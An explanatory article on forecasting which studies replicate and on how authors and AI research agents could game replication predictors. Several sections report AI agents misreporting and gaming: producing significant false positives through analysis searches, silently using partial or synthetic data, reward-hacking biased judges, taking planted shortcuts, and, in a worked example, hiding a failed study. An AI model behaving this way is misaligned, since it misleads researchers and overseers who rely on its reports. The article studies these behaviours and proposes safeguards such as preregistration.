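There is no public evidence yet on which cues produced the improvement, or on whether the language models among the entries relied on the p-value, the wording, the topic or something else. The Center for Open Science requires teams to publish their forecasts and a detailed description of their methods. It also promised a fuller analysis of the competition for autumn 2026, but that analysis does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

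The published results also lack the most informative comparison, a forecast based only on the p-value. The organisers compared the teams with a constant and, in round 1, with random numbers. If a simple formula like Vu and Faridani's had scored as well as the winners in round 2, the other cues would have added nothing, whereas a score close to 0.25 would mean the winners had found useful information beyond the p-value. The organisers supplied p-values for many of the claims, so this baseline would be easy to calculate.

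### How well people do

SCORE also asked people to forecast replications in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants filled in paid surveys and traded contracts. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim, and the organisers then combined their individual estimates mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked both sets of forecasts against 37 high-powered replications. Both had a median AUC of 0.76. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and the groups 68%.

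Other summaries give slightly higher figures. The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for the markets, using the best metric for each, and The New York Times says the experts were right about three quarters of the time across 132 replications.

People therefore seem to predict better than the typical entry in round 2 of the challenge, which had an AUC of 0.66, but the comparison is uncertain. With 37 replications, the confidence interval for an AUC of 0.76 runs from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the machines forecast a different set of claims. According to the Center for Open Science preprint, the top models of round 2 did about as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. The best machines may now predict as well as the experts, though the typical one probably doesn't.

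People performed at about the same level in another recent test. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on classic findings in social psychology and decision making that students in Hong Kong were about to replicate. The correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.43, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.75. For a survey of the same forecasters, the correlation was 0.26. In earlier projects that Gordon and colleagues had pooled, the markets' correlation was 0.58, or an AUC of about 0.84.

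Human forecasts have also been less accurate on recent sets of claims than on older ones. Some of the gap between the models' cross-validated scores and their scores on new claims may therefore be due to the new claims being harder to predict, rather than to overfitting. The samples are too small to estimate how much.

People and machines both overestimate how many findings will replicate. The markets in the Hong Kong project predicted that 70% of the findings would replicate, and 57% did. Earlier markets had overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points. Subtracting a fixed amount from every price would correct most of this error without changing the ranking of the findings.

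There is a little evidence about the cues people use. Wintle, Smith and colleagues analysed the reasons participants gave in structured group forecasts, which were 84% accurate. The more accurate participants more often mentioned effect size and reputation, such as that of the research field. Coded-feature models also use these cues, although the participants could combine them with an understanding of the study.

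In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from plausibility alone and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. The replications had already taken place, but the comparison is useful because it changes one cue while keeping the findings the same. Knowing the strength of the evidence improved accuracy by about as much as judging plausibility had improved on guessing.

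### Forecasts that don't score the manuscript

All of these machine forecasts depend on what authors wrote or on records about them. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model in place of the participants. They gave the model the questions from an experiment, collected 1,000 sets of answers for each version, and ran the original statistical test on them. If the effect appeared in the simulated answers, they predicted that the study would replicate.

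In one experiment, people say whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $20 on a purchase. They are more willing when the item is cheap than when it is expensive, and Many Labs 2 confirmed this with 7,228 participants. The method succeeds here if the model's answers show the same difference. The journal's prestige and the confidence of the prose can't affect the forecast, because the model is never given the paper.

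The team tested four language models on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, nine of which had replicated. The best result they highlight is an F1 score of 77%, from the small open model Mistral 7B. Always answering "replicates" would score slightly higher, with an F1 of 78% (precision 9/14, recall 1).

F1 is a poor measure here, however, because it gives no credit for correctly identifying failures. Mistral produced usable answers for only 11 studies, and its precision and recall imply the following results:

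| | Replicated with people | Failed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Effect appeared in the simulation | 5 | 1 |
| Effect did not appear | 2 | 3 |

The model was right about 8 of the 11 studies, while always answering "replicates" would have been right about 7. The model caught three of the four failures, and the constant answer would have caught none. A difference of one study is no evidence of a real signal, especially since the team tried 15 combinations of model and settings, though the signal may still be real.

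The results also depended heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At low temperatures, the simulated participants gave nearly identical answers. An effect size is a difference divided by the spread of the answers, so effect sizes rose as high as 21.6, whereas no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2. At the highest temperature, Mistral produced so much nonsense that only five studies remained usable.

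The outcomes in this test were already known. Many Labs 2 appeared in 2018, and some of its experiments are famous, so the models' training text may have described both the effects and whether they replicated. The models are also small or old by current standards. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model could simulate a new study.

In The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, teams will forecast the results of randomised trials from their pre-analysis plans alone. Researchers set out their methods in these plans before seeing the data, so forecasters will have no p-value, observed effect size or discussion section. The tournament should show how much a machine can infer from a study's design and hypothesis, although forecasting a trial's result isn't the same as predicting whether it will replicate.

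### How much a score adds for a new claim

Round 2 of the challenge gives the best estimate of how much the available cues can contribute, because it had the largest set of claims on which the models had any success. A score with an AUC of 0.66 accounts for about 8% of the variation in replication outcomes, while the experts' AUC of 0.76 corresponds to about 20%.

The scores were useful almost entirely at the two ends of the scale. Studies in the top fifth replicated at 78% and those in the bottom fifth at 33%, compared with 55% overall. The middle three fifths must then have replicated at about 55% on average, which is the same as the overall rate. A funder could reasonably use the lowest scores to choose which studies to replicate first, but a third of those studies would replicate, and more than a fifth of the studies with the highest scores would fail.

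In the projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 46 percentage points more often than the rest. That gap is as large as the one in round 2, even though this cutoff divides all of the findings and the round 2 gap is only between the top and bottom fifths. The older claims may have been easier to forecast, and p-values may be less informative in SCORE, which covers a much wider range of fields and methods. Until someone tests the p-value alone on the challenge's claims, there is no good evidence that journal, author record or wording improves forecasts of replications whose outcomes are still unknown.

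## What happens to a cue when authors aim at the score

SCORE's papers appeared between 2009 and 2018, when their authors had no reason to write for a replication predictor. The same is true of nearly all the other papers in this field's training and test data. So even the tests on unpublished replications measured how well a score works when nobody is trying to raise it. If journals or funders start to act on the score, authors will have a reason to raise it, and the correlations found in older papers may no longer hold.

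### A cue under pressure

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers. Half report strong studies, which have a 70% chance of replicating, and half report weak ones, which have a 30% chance. A text feature t, such as a detailed description of the procedure, appears in 80% of the papers on strong studies and 20% of those on weak ones. The feature has no effect on replication and predicts it only because the strength of the study, q, affects both.

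Of the 500 papers with the feature, 400 are strong, so 62% replicate. Of the 500 without it, 100 are strong, so 38% replicate. A predictor trained on these papers will score papers with the feature at 0.62 and papers without it at 0.38.

Now a quarter of all authors learn about the predictor and make sure their papers have the feature, whether their studies are strong or weak. As a result, 25 more strong papers and 100 more weak ones have it. Only 57% of the papers with the feature now replicate, but the predictor still gives them 0.62. The table shows what happens as more authors respond.

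| Authors who respond | Papers with the feature | Correlation between t and q | Average score | Replication rate | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.62 | 0.236 |
| A quarter | 625 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 50% | 0.59 | 0.243 |
| Half | 750 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.250 |
| All | 1,000 | none | 0.62 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.264 |

Once half of the authors respond, the predictor's Brier score is no better than that of always forecasting 0.5. Retraining it on the new papers would correct the inflated scores, but the AUC would stay at 0.56 because the feature carries less information.

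The cue loses more of its accuracy if researchers with weak studies are more likely to add the feature. If all of them add it and no researcher with a strong study does, 48% of papers with the feature replicate, compared with 70% of those without it, so the feature now predicts a lower chance of replication. Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar reversal for complex writing in AI-assisted preprints, though they measured publication, not replication.

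Authors can also raise their score more by adding the feature to a weak study than by running a strong one. In this example, the average weak paper scores 0.43. If its authors run a strong study instead and ignore the feature, their expected score rises to 0.57 and their chance of replication rises from 30% to 70%. If they keep the weak study and add the feature, their score rises to 0.62.

A real predictor uses many features, some much harder to fake than a detailed description. The example shows only what happens to a cue that authors can change freely.

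### When a scoring rule leads to improvement

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. They ask when people who know a scoring rule will respond by improving and when they will only look better. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, assume that a person with features x chooses the change a that maximizes

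f(x + a) − c(a; x),

which is the new score minus the cost of the change. They then compare the average true outcome before and after everyone responds. If it rises, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. In the example above, the replication rate stays at 50%, so the rule encourages gaming.

Their main result is that any method that can reliably design rules for improvement must also solve a problem of causal inference. Suppose we know that two variables are directly linked, but not which one affects the other. We treat one as the outcome and let people change only the other. If some scoring rule can improve the outcome, the variable that people can change must affect it. If no rule can, the influence runs the other way. A method that always finds a good rule when there is one, and otherwise reports that there is none, would therefore reveal the direction of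 every link. Observational data generally can't reveal these directions, so no method can do this from observational data alone. (The proof assumes that wherever one variable affects another, some change in the first would improve the second.)

For replication, more training papers of the usual kind would not solve the problem, because the labels record which studies replicated but not which would have replicated if their authors had done something differently. Miller and colleagues still allow for good incentives, because causal knowledge can come from experiments or theory. Statistical theory, for example, already shows that recruiting more people makes a given study more reliable.

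A rule can also improve outcomes by rewarding a feature that has no causal effect on them. The sample size printed in a paper doesn't affect replication, but an honest author can raise it only by recruiting more people. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the result depends on the cost function. Let a be the change in a cause and b the change in its visible sign, and let the score depend only on the sign. If the cost is ½(a² + b²), people choose a = 0 and b = 1, so they game the score without changing the cause. If the cost is ½(1.25a² − ab + b²), they choose a = 0.5 and b = 1.25, and the outcome improves too, because the −ab term lowers the cost of changing both together.

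Another way to learn about causes is to observe how people respond to a score. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who doesn't know which features matter and uses people's strategic behaviour to find out. A journal could publish its scoring rule, wait for authors to respond and then replicate some of the new papers. If authors had added a feature and their studies replicated no more often, the feature would probably not be a cause of replicability. But detecting a rise in the replication rate from 50% to 62% with 80% power would take about 520 replications, split between two groups, which is more than three times the number of papers SCORE replicated.

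### The dispute over gaming replication scores

Altmejd and colleagues expected the use of their model to change how scientists work, in some ways for the better. Because interaction effects lower the predicted chance of replication, scientists might stop searching for them or use larger samples to study them. Other responses would only weaken the model. For example, if all authors shortened their papers without changing the research, paper length would gradually lose its predictive value. The team also warns that its correlations don't identify causal mechanisms, so the consequences of changing research practices are unknown.

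The hopeful part of this argument depends on authors responding honestly. An author who wants a smaller p-value can recruit more participants or try more analyses, and the model predicts a higher chance of replication either way.

In the same paper, Altmejd and colleagues suggest that an editor could require authors to replicate their own study whenever its score is below 0.7. They estimate that only 10% of nonreplicable findings would then get through, but this figure comes from papers whose authors did not know about the threshold. An author whose paper scored 0.66 would have a strong incentive to gain another 0.04 by editing it, since a replication costs far more.

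Molly Crockett's group, whose 2023 letter also raised the problem of distribution shift, is more pessimistic about text models. Two of its members argue in AI Snake Oil that authors can easily change the features these models use, so the 2023 model "wouldn't be useful for long". They expect the problem to be worst when the scores influence important decisions, such as who gets funding. The 2023 paper doesn't recommend its model to funders, but they note that one of its authors later said in an interview that funding agencies could use it.

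The worry is more serious if text models work for the reason Brian Uzzi gave Kellogg Insight, which is that authors unknowingly reveal their doubts in their wording. An author who knows about this signal can remove it, and a chatbot can remove it while rewriting the paper for other reasons.

Wu, Yang and Uzzi replied to their critics, but none of the arguments that the critics report from the reply is about gaming.

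The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different models. Altmejd and colleagues' random forest depends mostly on p-values and effect sizes, which are hard to improve honestly, while a text model depends on words, which are very easy to change. Whether a text model would soon become useless depends on how many authors respond. In the example above, its AUC falls only from 0.62 to 0.59 when a quarter of them do. But most biomedical papers already show signs of AI-assisted writing, so a popular writing tool that tends to produce high-scoring phrases could change most papers without any author intending to game the score.

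### Experiments that edit a paper and rescore it

No one appears to have published an experiment that rewrote papers without changing the underlying studies and then rescored them with a replication predictor. AI Snake Oil states that authors can easily game replication scores by changing their style, and cites the reanalysis of the 2023 model. But that reanalysis only correlated scores with features of existing papers. An editing experiment would take little work, since Mottelson and Kontogiorgos have published the code for their version of the model.

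The closest test of a forecasting model comes from *LLM4Impact* (2026), which describes a system for predicting a paper's impact. The researchers edited the abstracts of 20 computer science papers and compared the fifth-year forecasts before and after. In the larger of two versions, shuffling the sentences lowered the forecast by only 1.3, while replacing the abstract with a generic template lowered it by 58.5. The forecasts evidently depend much more on an abstract's content than on the order of its sentences. However, these edits removed or scrambled information, which an author trying to raise a score would not do.

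There is much more evidence on language models that grade papers as peer reviewers would. *Style over Substance?* gives the clearest results on wording. The researchers took 504 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each paper and told it to leave the scientific content unchanged. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the confident ones had 0.8. Six other language models then reviewed both versions.

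All six gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.0. The average difference ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Rewriting the papers to resemble native or non-native English made little difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for the confident versions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and did the reverse for 3%. Its scores for the original papers still distinguished accepted from rejected submissions with an AUC of 0.71, comparable to the better replication predictors, so a test on those papers alone would not have revealed the preference.

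Making an ordinary paper sound more confident could raise its score less than these comparisons suggest. The originals had only 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, so the cautious versions were unusually cautious. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a separate test with three of the models, adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores in every case, while adding boosters to cautious papers did not reliably raise them. Hedges are also hard to add without weakening a claim. The cautious versions scored 0.895 on an automated check of factual consistency, compared with at least 0.96 for the others.

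Authors who use a chatbot usually ask for a general rewrite. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model revise each of 60 ICLR papers once, using an AI-written review and no human supervision. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of ten across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

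The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words but also more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". Since hedges lowered scores in the more controlled experiment, something else in the rewrites must have raised the scores. Changes in content may have contributed, because the rewriting model occasionally added interpretations that the results didn't support. The rewritten papers also became more similar to one another, as one would expect when many authors aim for the same score.

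In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) criticize this design because its prompt doesn't limit the model to cosmetic edits. They had a model revise 984 language-technology papers over ten rounds, using its own reviews as feedback. One setting allowed only superficial edits, and another encouraged the model to get the paper accepted by any means, even by inventing results. They report that gaming the reviews works in specific scenarios, with overall scores rising for 36% of the papers. The same model revised and reviewed the papers, so the results may not hold for an author who doesn't know which model will review the paper.

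Repeated feedback produced the largest gains. Yang, Sha and colleagues (*No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, 2026) built a system that revised more than 500 recent preprints over up to eight rounds and kept a revision only if the reviews improved. The system could change framing and discussion, but not the experiments, figures, proofs or numerical results. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten across three reviewing models, and 75% of papers gained at least one point.

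On a subset of the papers, the system raised scores by 1.53 points with one reviewing model and 1.02 with another, while a single rewrite raised them by only 0.33 and 0.25. An agent that revised papers repeatedly, but was not told to game the reviewer, raised them by 0.90 and 0.55. An agent can therefore raise scores considerably by keeping the changes that the reviewer scores higher, without planning to deceive it.

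Scores levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 for papers that lacked important experiments. The models' reviews were more positive about a paper's strengths after 86% of revisions, but more severe about its weaknesses after 32%. Part of the gain in scores may be a winner's curse, because a system that keeps the highest-scoring of several versions will sometimes keep one that got lucky reviews. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting several reviews of each version.

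| Experiment | Papers | What changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Style over Substance?* | 504 | Confident instead of cautious wording | +0.1 to +0.8 out of 10 |
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 | One automated rewrite | +0.45 out of 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Over 500 | Framing, over up to eight rounds of feedback | +1.21 out of 10 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 | Ten rounds of edits, from cosmetic to dishonest | Higher for 36% of papers |

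These results probably apply best to replication predictors that are themselves language models reading the whole paper. A model that uses only the p-value and effect size would be unaffected by edits that left those numbers alone. The text models of Yang, Wu and Uzzi fall in between, since they respond to word frequencies but not to the order of an argument. Peer reviewers have some reason to give a clearer paper a higher score, but clarity shouldn't raise a replication prediction, because better framing can't change the result of a replication.

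To test directly whether rewriting makes a replication predictor less accurate, researchers would need to rewrite papers with known replication outcomes and compare the predictor's AUC before and after. Measuring the average change in score wouldn't be enough, because if every paper's score rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the scores could be recalibrated. Nobody seems to have run this test, or to have optimized papers against a replication predictor over several rounds. Nor has anyone replicated studies whose authors were trying to raise such a score, which is the only way to find out whether those authors improved their research.

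### How researchers responded to thresholds and checklists

For decades, researchers have aimed for p-values below 0.05 because most journals required them. The surplus of published results just under that threshold shows that many researchers reached it by selecting analyses or studies. Such pressure doesn't always make a cue useless, since findings with very small p-values have still replicated far more often than the rest.

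Very small p-values may remain informative because few authors aim for anything lower than the 0.05 threshold. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tries analyses until the p-value falls below 0.05 has only a one in ten chance of also getting below 0.005, so most of the false results end up between 0.005 and 0.05.

A replication predictor would give authors a reason to seek p-values further below 0.05, because its score keeps rising as the p-value falls. If authors searched until they got below 0.005, all of their false results would land in the range that is now the most trustworthy. The past record of p-values is therefore weak evidence that they would still predict replication once authors aim at the score.

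Checklists ask authors to confirm good practices directly. In 2024, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS offered authors an assistant based on GPT-4 to test their answers to its 15-question checklist, which covered matters such as error bars, limitations and access to data. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, report that authors submitted 234 papers. In a survey with 78 responses, over 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers, and 35 respondents described specific changes. Participants had little reason to game the assistant, because they had volunteered and reviewers never saw the results.

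In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper twice, and they usually wrote much longer justifications for their checklist answers the second time. Some of the added text probably described real changes to the paper. But when Goldberg and colleagues used AI to rewrite justifications and included fabricated ones, the checklist assistant became significantly more lenient. Longer and better justifications can come from authors who fixed a problem or from authors who only claimed to, and someone who reads only the checklist may not be able to tell which.

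## Which cues a research agent can move and which it cannot

A research agent can rewrite a paper in minutes, but it has to recruit more people to double the number of participants. The table sorts the cues by what an agent has to do to change them.

| Cues | What it takes to change them | Is the finding then likelier to hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and length | A rewrite | No |
| Reported p-value, effect size and effect type | Another analysis of the same data | Only if the new analysis corrects a mistake |
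| True sample size and quality of measurement | More participants or better instruments | Yes, if the result is still positive |
| Subfield, journal and research question | A choice made beforehand | The question matters, the label doesn't |
| Registration dates, raw-data logs and independent replications | Access to records that others hold | No, but misreporting becomes harder |

Rewriting a paper takes almost no effort and doesn't change the study. A fuller description of the procedure may help a replication team repeat the study closely, but that is the only real benefit, and it is small. An agent can learn which wording is rewarded without being told. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models trained with a judge that favoured certain words, or answers that praised themselves, kept gaining reward while an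 unbiased measure of their work stalled or fell. In two other settings the models never exploited the judge's bias, perhaps because they rarely produced the favoured behaviour and so never learned that it raised their reward.

An agent can change a reported p-value by excluding some participants, adding control variables or switching to another outcome. These choices also change the effect size, and the agent can change the effect type by describing an interaction as an effect within one subgroup. A changed analysis isn't proof of gaming, because a second analysis is sometimes an improvement. *Fisher-R1* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in its data, fitted an ordinary linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. Replacing that regression would have been good practice.

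Larger samples and better measurement both make a positive result more trustworthy. Each additional participant costs money, though, and an agent limited to an existing dataset can't add any. Better measurement can partly substitute for a larger sample. Replacing a questionnaire that has a reliability of 0.5 with one that has a reliability of 0.8 makes a small correlation as easy to detect as it would have been with 1.6 times as many people.

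An agent chooses its question, and with it the subfield, before it collects any data. This choice affects replicability because some questions have answers that are much easier to confirm. Sending the same manuscript to another journal or adding a well-cited co-author affects only the prediction.

A registry's timestamp, a survey company's log of who took part and the result of someone else's replication are beyond an agent's control only if the agent can neither edit them nor choose which ones count. For example, an agent could register twenty plans and cite only the one that worked, so the registry has to show all twenty.

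### A worked example

Suppose an agent tests whether a reminder makes people save more, and whether it works better for women than for men. In the study, 40 women and 40 men get the reminder, and another 40 of each do not. The planned test of the interaction gives p = 0.04, and the agent's write-up is vague.

The agent's reward comes from a simple invented predictor that works in log-odds, where a value of x means a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x). The predictor starts at 0.3, subtracts 1 for an interaction, adds 0.5 for detailed and confident wording, and adds 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.005. It leaves out sample size because the p-value already reflects it. The agent's paper gets 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which is a score of 0.33.

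The real chance of replication depends on how often such interactions exist. Assume that one in ten is real, and that a study with 160 people per group would detect a real one 80% of the time. The agent's smaller study then had only 29% power. A result at p = 0.04 is about 6.7 times as likely if the interaction is real as if it isn't, which raises the probability that it is real from 10% to 42.5%. A replication with 160 people per group would therefore succeed with a probability of

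0.425 × 0.80 + 0.575 × 0.025 = 0.35.

The agent now tries to raise its score.

| What the agent does | Predicted score | Real chance of replication |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the original paper | 0.33 | 35% |
| Rewrites it in detailed, confident prose | 0.45 | 35% |
| Searches for another analysis and finds p = 0.004 | 0.79 | 35% |
| Presents the interaction as a main effect | 0.91 | 35% |
| Runs a new study with 160 per group and gets p = 0.002 | 0.79 | 79% |
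| Runs the same new study and finds nothing significant | Nothing to submit | 13% |

The search uses the same 160 people. If the planned test already used all the information in their data about the interaction, the smaller p-value adds no evidence.

The agent can relabel the result by writing that the reminder increased saving "among women", which leads whoever codes the paper to record a main effect. The claim still rests on the interaction test, so its chance of replicating is the same. If the agent instead replaced the claim with a test of women alone, a real effect would be easier to confirm, because the standard error of that comparison is about 30% smaller than the interaction's. But the paper would no longer answer the original question of whether women and men respond differently.

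The new study needs 640 people. The agent writes it up clearly and honestly reports the result as an interaction, so the study scores 0.79. The search had produced the same score without collecting new data.

A new study with 160 people per group is a replication, so it has only a 35% chance of a significant result. Averaged over both outcomes, the chance that the next replication succeeds is still 35%, because collecting data doesn't make an interaction real. Running the study does improve the set of claims that the agent reports. But if a null result scores zero, the agent can expect a score of about 0.23 from running the new study, compared with a guaranteed 0.91 from editing the old one. The agent would also score higher by hiding a failed new study and submitting the old one than by reporting the failure.

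### Inflated samples and obvious questions

The predictor reads the sample size from the paper, so an agent can change it as easily as any other sentence unless somebody checks it against the data. An agent could count trials as people or leave excluded participants in the total. It could also duplicate every row of its dataset, which would shrink the standard error by a factor of √2 and turn the p-value of 0.04 in the example into 0.004. Comparing the reported number of participants with the survey company's own log would catch all of these.

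Agents have already changed their data without documenting it, though not necessarily to inflate a sample. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. Both sometimes used only part of the dataset they were given, or generated a synthetic one, without mentioning it in the papers they produced.

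A harder case is an agent that earns high scores honestly by testing only obvious hypotheses. In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses and 80% power, 200 hypotheses were true and 72.5% of the significant findings replicated. If 900 were true, 89% would replicate. The higher score for the second set of findings is justified, but readers learn much less from it, because a significant result raises the probability that a hypothesis is true only from 90% to 99%, compared with 20% to 80% in the first set.

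Improving the predictor would not stop an agent from favoring obvious findings, because those findings really are more replicable. The reward's designer would have to reward informativeness separately, for example by asking experts to forecast each result in advance and giving a larger reward for results they did not expect. That extra reward would bring back the incentive to produce surprising false positives, so it would also have to depend on replication.

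Avoiding interactions is a milder version of the same strategy, and Altmejd and colleagues thought it could be an improvement. But whether a drug works better for some patients than for others is a question about an interaction. An agent that never tests interactions will have a good replication record but won't be able to tell doctors which patients benefit more.

### What agents do when asked for a significant result

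The search in the worked example is realistic. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants and outcomes such as earnings, debt and health. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and let the agents choose the outcome, the sample restrictions and the details of the regression.

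With no effect in the data, a test of a single planned hypothesis would have been significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. The analyses themselves were sound, and the false positives came from choosing them after seeing the results. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's code on thousands of new datasets with no effect, it gave significant results only 4% to 6% of the time.

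Luna did the same with data from three published economics studies in which the researchers had made sure that the treatment had no effect. It reported a significant result in 97% of 102 cases. The prompt contained no request for p-hacking, and it included an instruction to discuss the fact that the finding was exploratory.

Agents don't always search for significance. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave them a famous dataset on fast-food restaurants before and after a rise in the minimum wage, and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the smallest p-value out of about 30 results, and its choices showed no sign of depending on significance. The same model reported a false positive in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another. Luna's p-values on the restaurant data bunched just below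 0.05, as p-values do in human literatures where researchers have searched for significance.

Many of the agents tried to correct for the number of tests they ran. Opus, Sonnet and Sol did so for nearly all of their significant findings in the simulated trials, and counted a median of more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as their main result, and they included it in the opening of the report for at most a quarter of the significant findings. A predictor that extracts one p-value per paper would miss the correction.

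Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether an agent's assigned opinions affect its conclusions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models to the same data and chose one to report. The conclusions tended to follow the assigned belief, even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, they found the same pattern with Sonnet 4.6 but not with Sonnet 5.5 or Luna. Newer models seem harder to steer with a persona, though a request for a compelling finding still steers them.

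An agent can also misreport without searching. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. Telling the agents that the researcher opposed immigration changed their methods but not their estimates or conclusions. Telling them to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code runs that declared support from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be significant. Such misreporting affects a predictor that uses the abstract's claim more than one that uses the coefficients.

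Refusals offer limited protection. According to Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, models refuse an explicit request to p-hack but comply when the user presents the same task as legitimate exploration. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), which describes agents that help a company compare versions of its product, a user made such a request by asking the agent to look for valid reasons to remove an inconvenient date from the data.

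All of these agents were responding to a prompt, and none had been trained on a reward for significance or predicted replicability. Such training could make the behaviour more consistent. The closest evidence comes from agents told to maximise a score. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but was useless on new data. The agents took the shortcut in 57% of runs. A warning against shortcuts lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points, and in the runs where they cheated, most of the agents had recognised the problem. On a task with no real pattern to find, judges classed only 16% of runs as cheating. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now several versions old.

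### Dropping the cues that are easy to change

The simplest remedy is to withhold the cues that an agent can move from the predictor. Rewriting a paper can't raise its score if the predictor never receives the prose. For the studies that Herzenstein and colleagues analysed, withholding the prose would lower the AUC by only about 0.03. Altmejd and colleagues say that they could also remove the authors' gender and seniority with only a small loss of predictive performance, though other features might still reveal them.

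A research agent's search can change both the p-value and the effect size, but dropping them is a much bigger loss because they carry most of the known signal. However, Herzenstein and colleagues fit some models without them and report no meaningful difference in performance between their models. Even so, a predictor without these statistics has to rely more on topic, authors and effect type, which is unfair to sound studies in low-scoring fields.

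A better option is to keep the p-value but accept it only from an analysis that the agent fixed in advance.

### Fixing the analysis before the data are seen

An agent that commits to one test before it sees any data can't search for a better one. If the plan is sensible, this doesn't reduce statistical power. In simulations with a real effect on employment, Gunsilius and colleagues found that a test specified in advance detected the effect 79% of the time. The analysis the agent chose itself would have detected an effect in new data only 68% of the time, partly because the agent sometimes picked an outcome that the programme had not changed.

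An agent with a fixed plan is less flexible, because it can follow up an unexpected pattern only as a hypothesis for another study. If the plan names an unsuitable method, as in the example with outliers, the agent is committed to that error too.

Somebody also has to enforce the registered plan by comparing it with the code that produced the reported number. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code wrote a research design that implied about 20 models per run and then fitted 53.

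A registration date proves little for existing data, because the agent may have seen the dataset or its published results during training. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the original minimum-wage paper in 19% of its runs on the restaurant data. Registration works best for data that nobody has collected yet.

Where no plan exists, it is possible to estimate afterwards how much an agent searched. Gunsilius and colleagues do this by restarting the agent many times on random subsamples of its data. They first run the reported analysis on each subsample to see whether its p-value there is at least as small as the original one. Then they count how often the restarted agent chooses that same analysis. The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by

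(chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is that small) / (overall chance of choosing it).

On the restaurant data, Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The multiplier was 1.72, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials with no effect, the median multiplier was 19, which would raise the p-value in the worked example from 0.004 to 0.076.

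The correction reduced false positives in the simulated trials from 98% to 5%, but it took 640 restarts per analysis. It gave no estimate for 19 of the 99 analyses because the agent never made the same choice again. In the simulations with a real effect, a version with 240 restarts detected it only 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for the planned test. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, which is reasonable for a cooperative assistant but risky if the agent's reward depends on the answer.

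### Keeping a record of the search

Readers can rarely tell from a finished paper how many analyses came before it. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review for major errors, and a majority of human experts approved 31 of 40. Most of the analyses were defensible individually, so the reviewers were not careless to approve them. Each agent cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes, so producing many defensible analyses is also cheap and quick.

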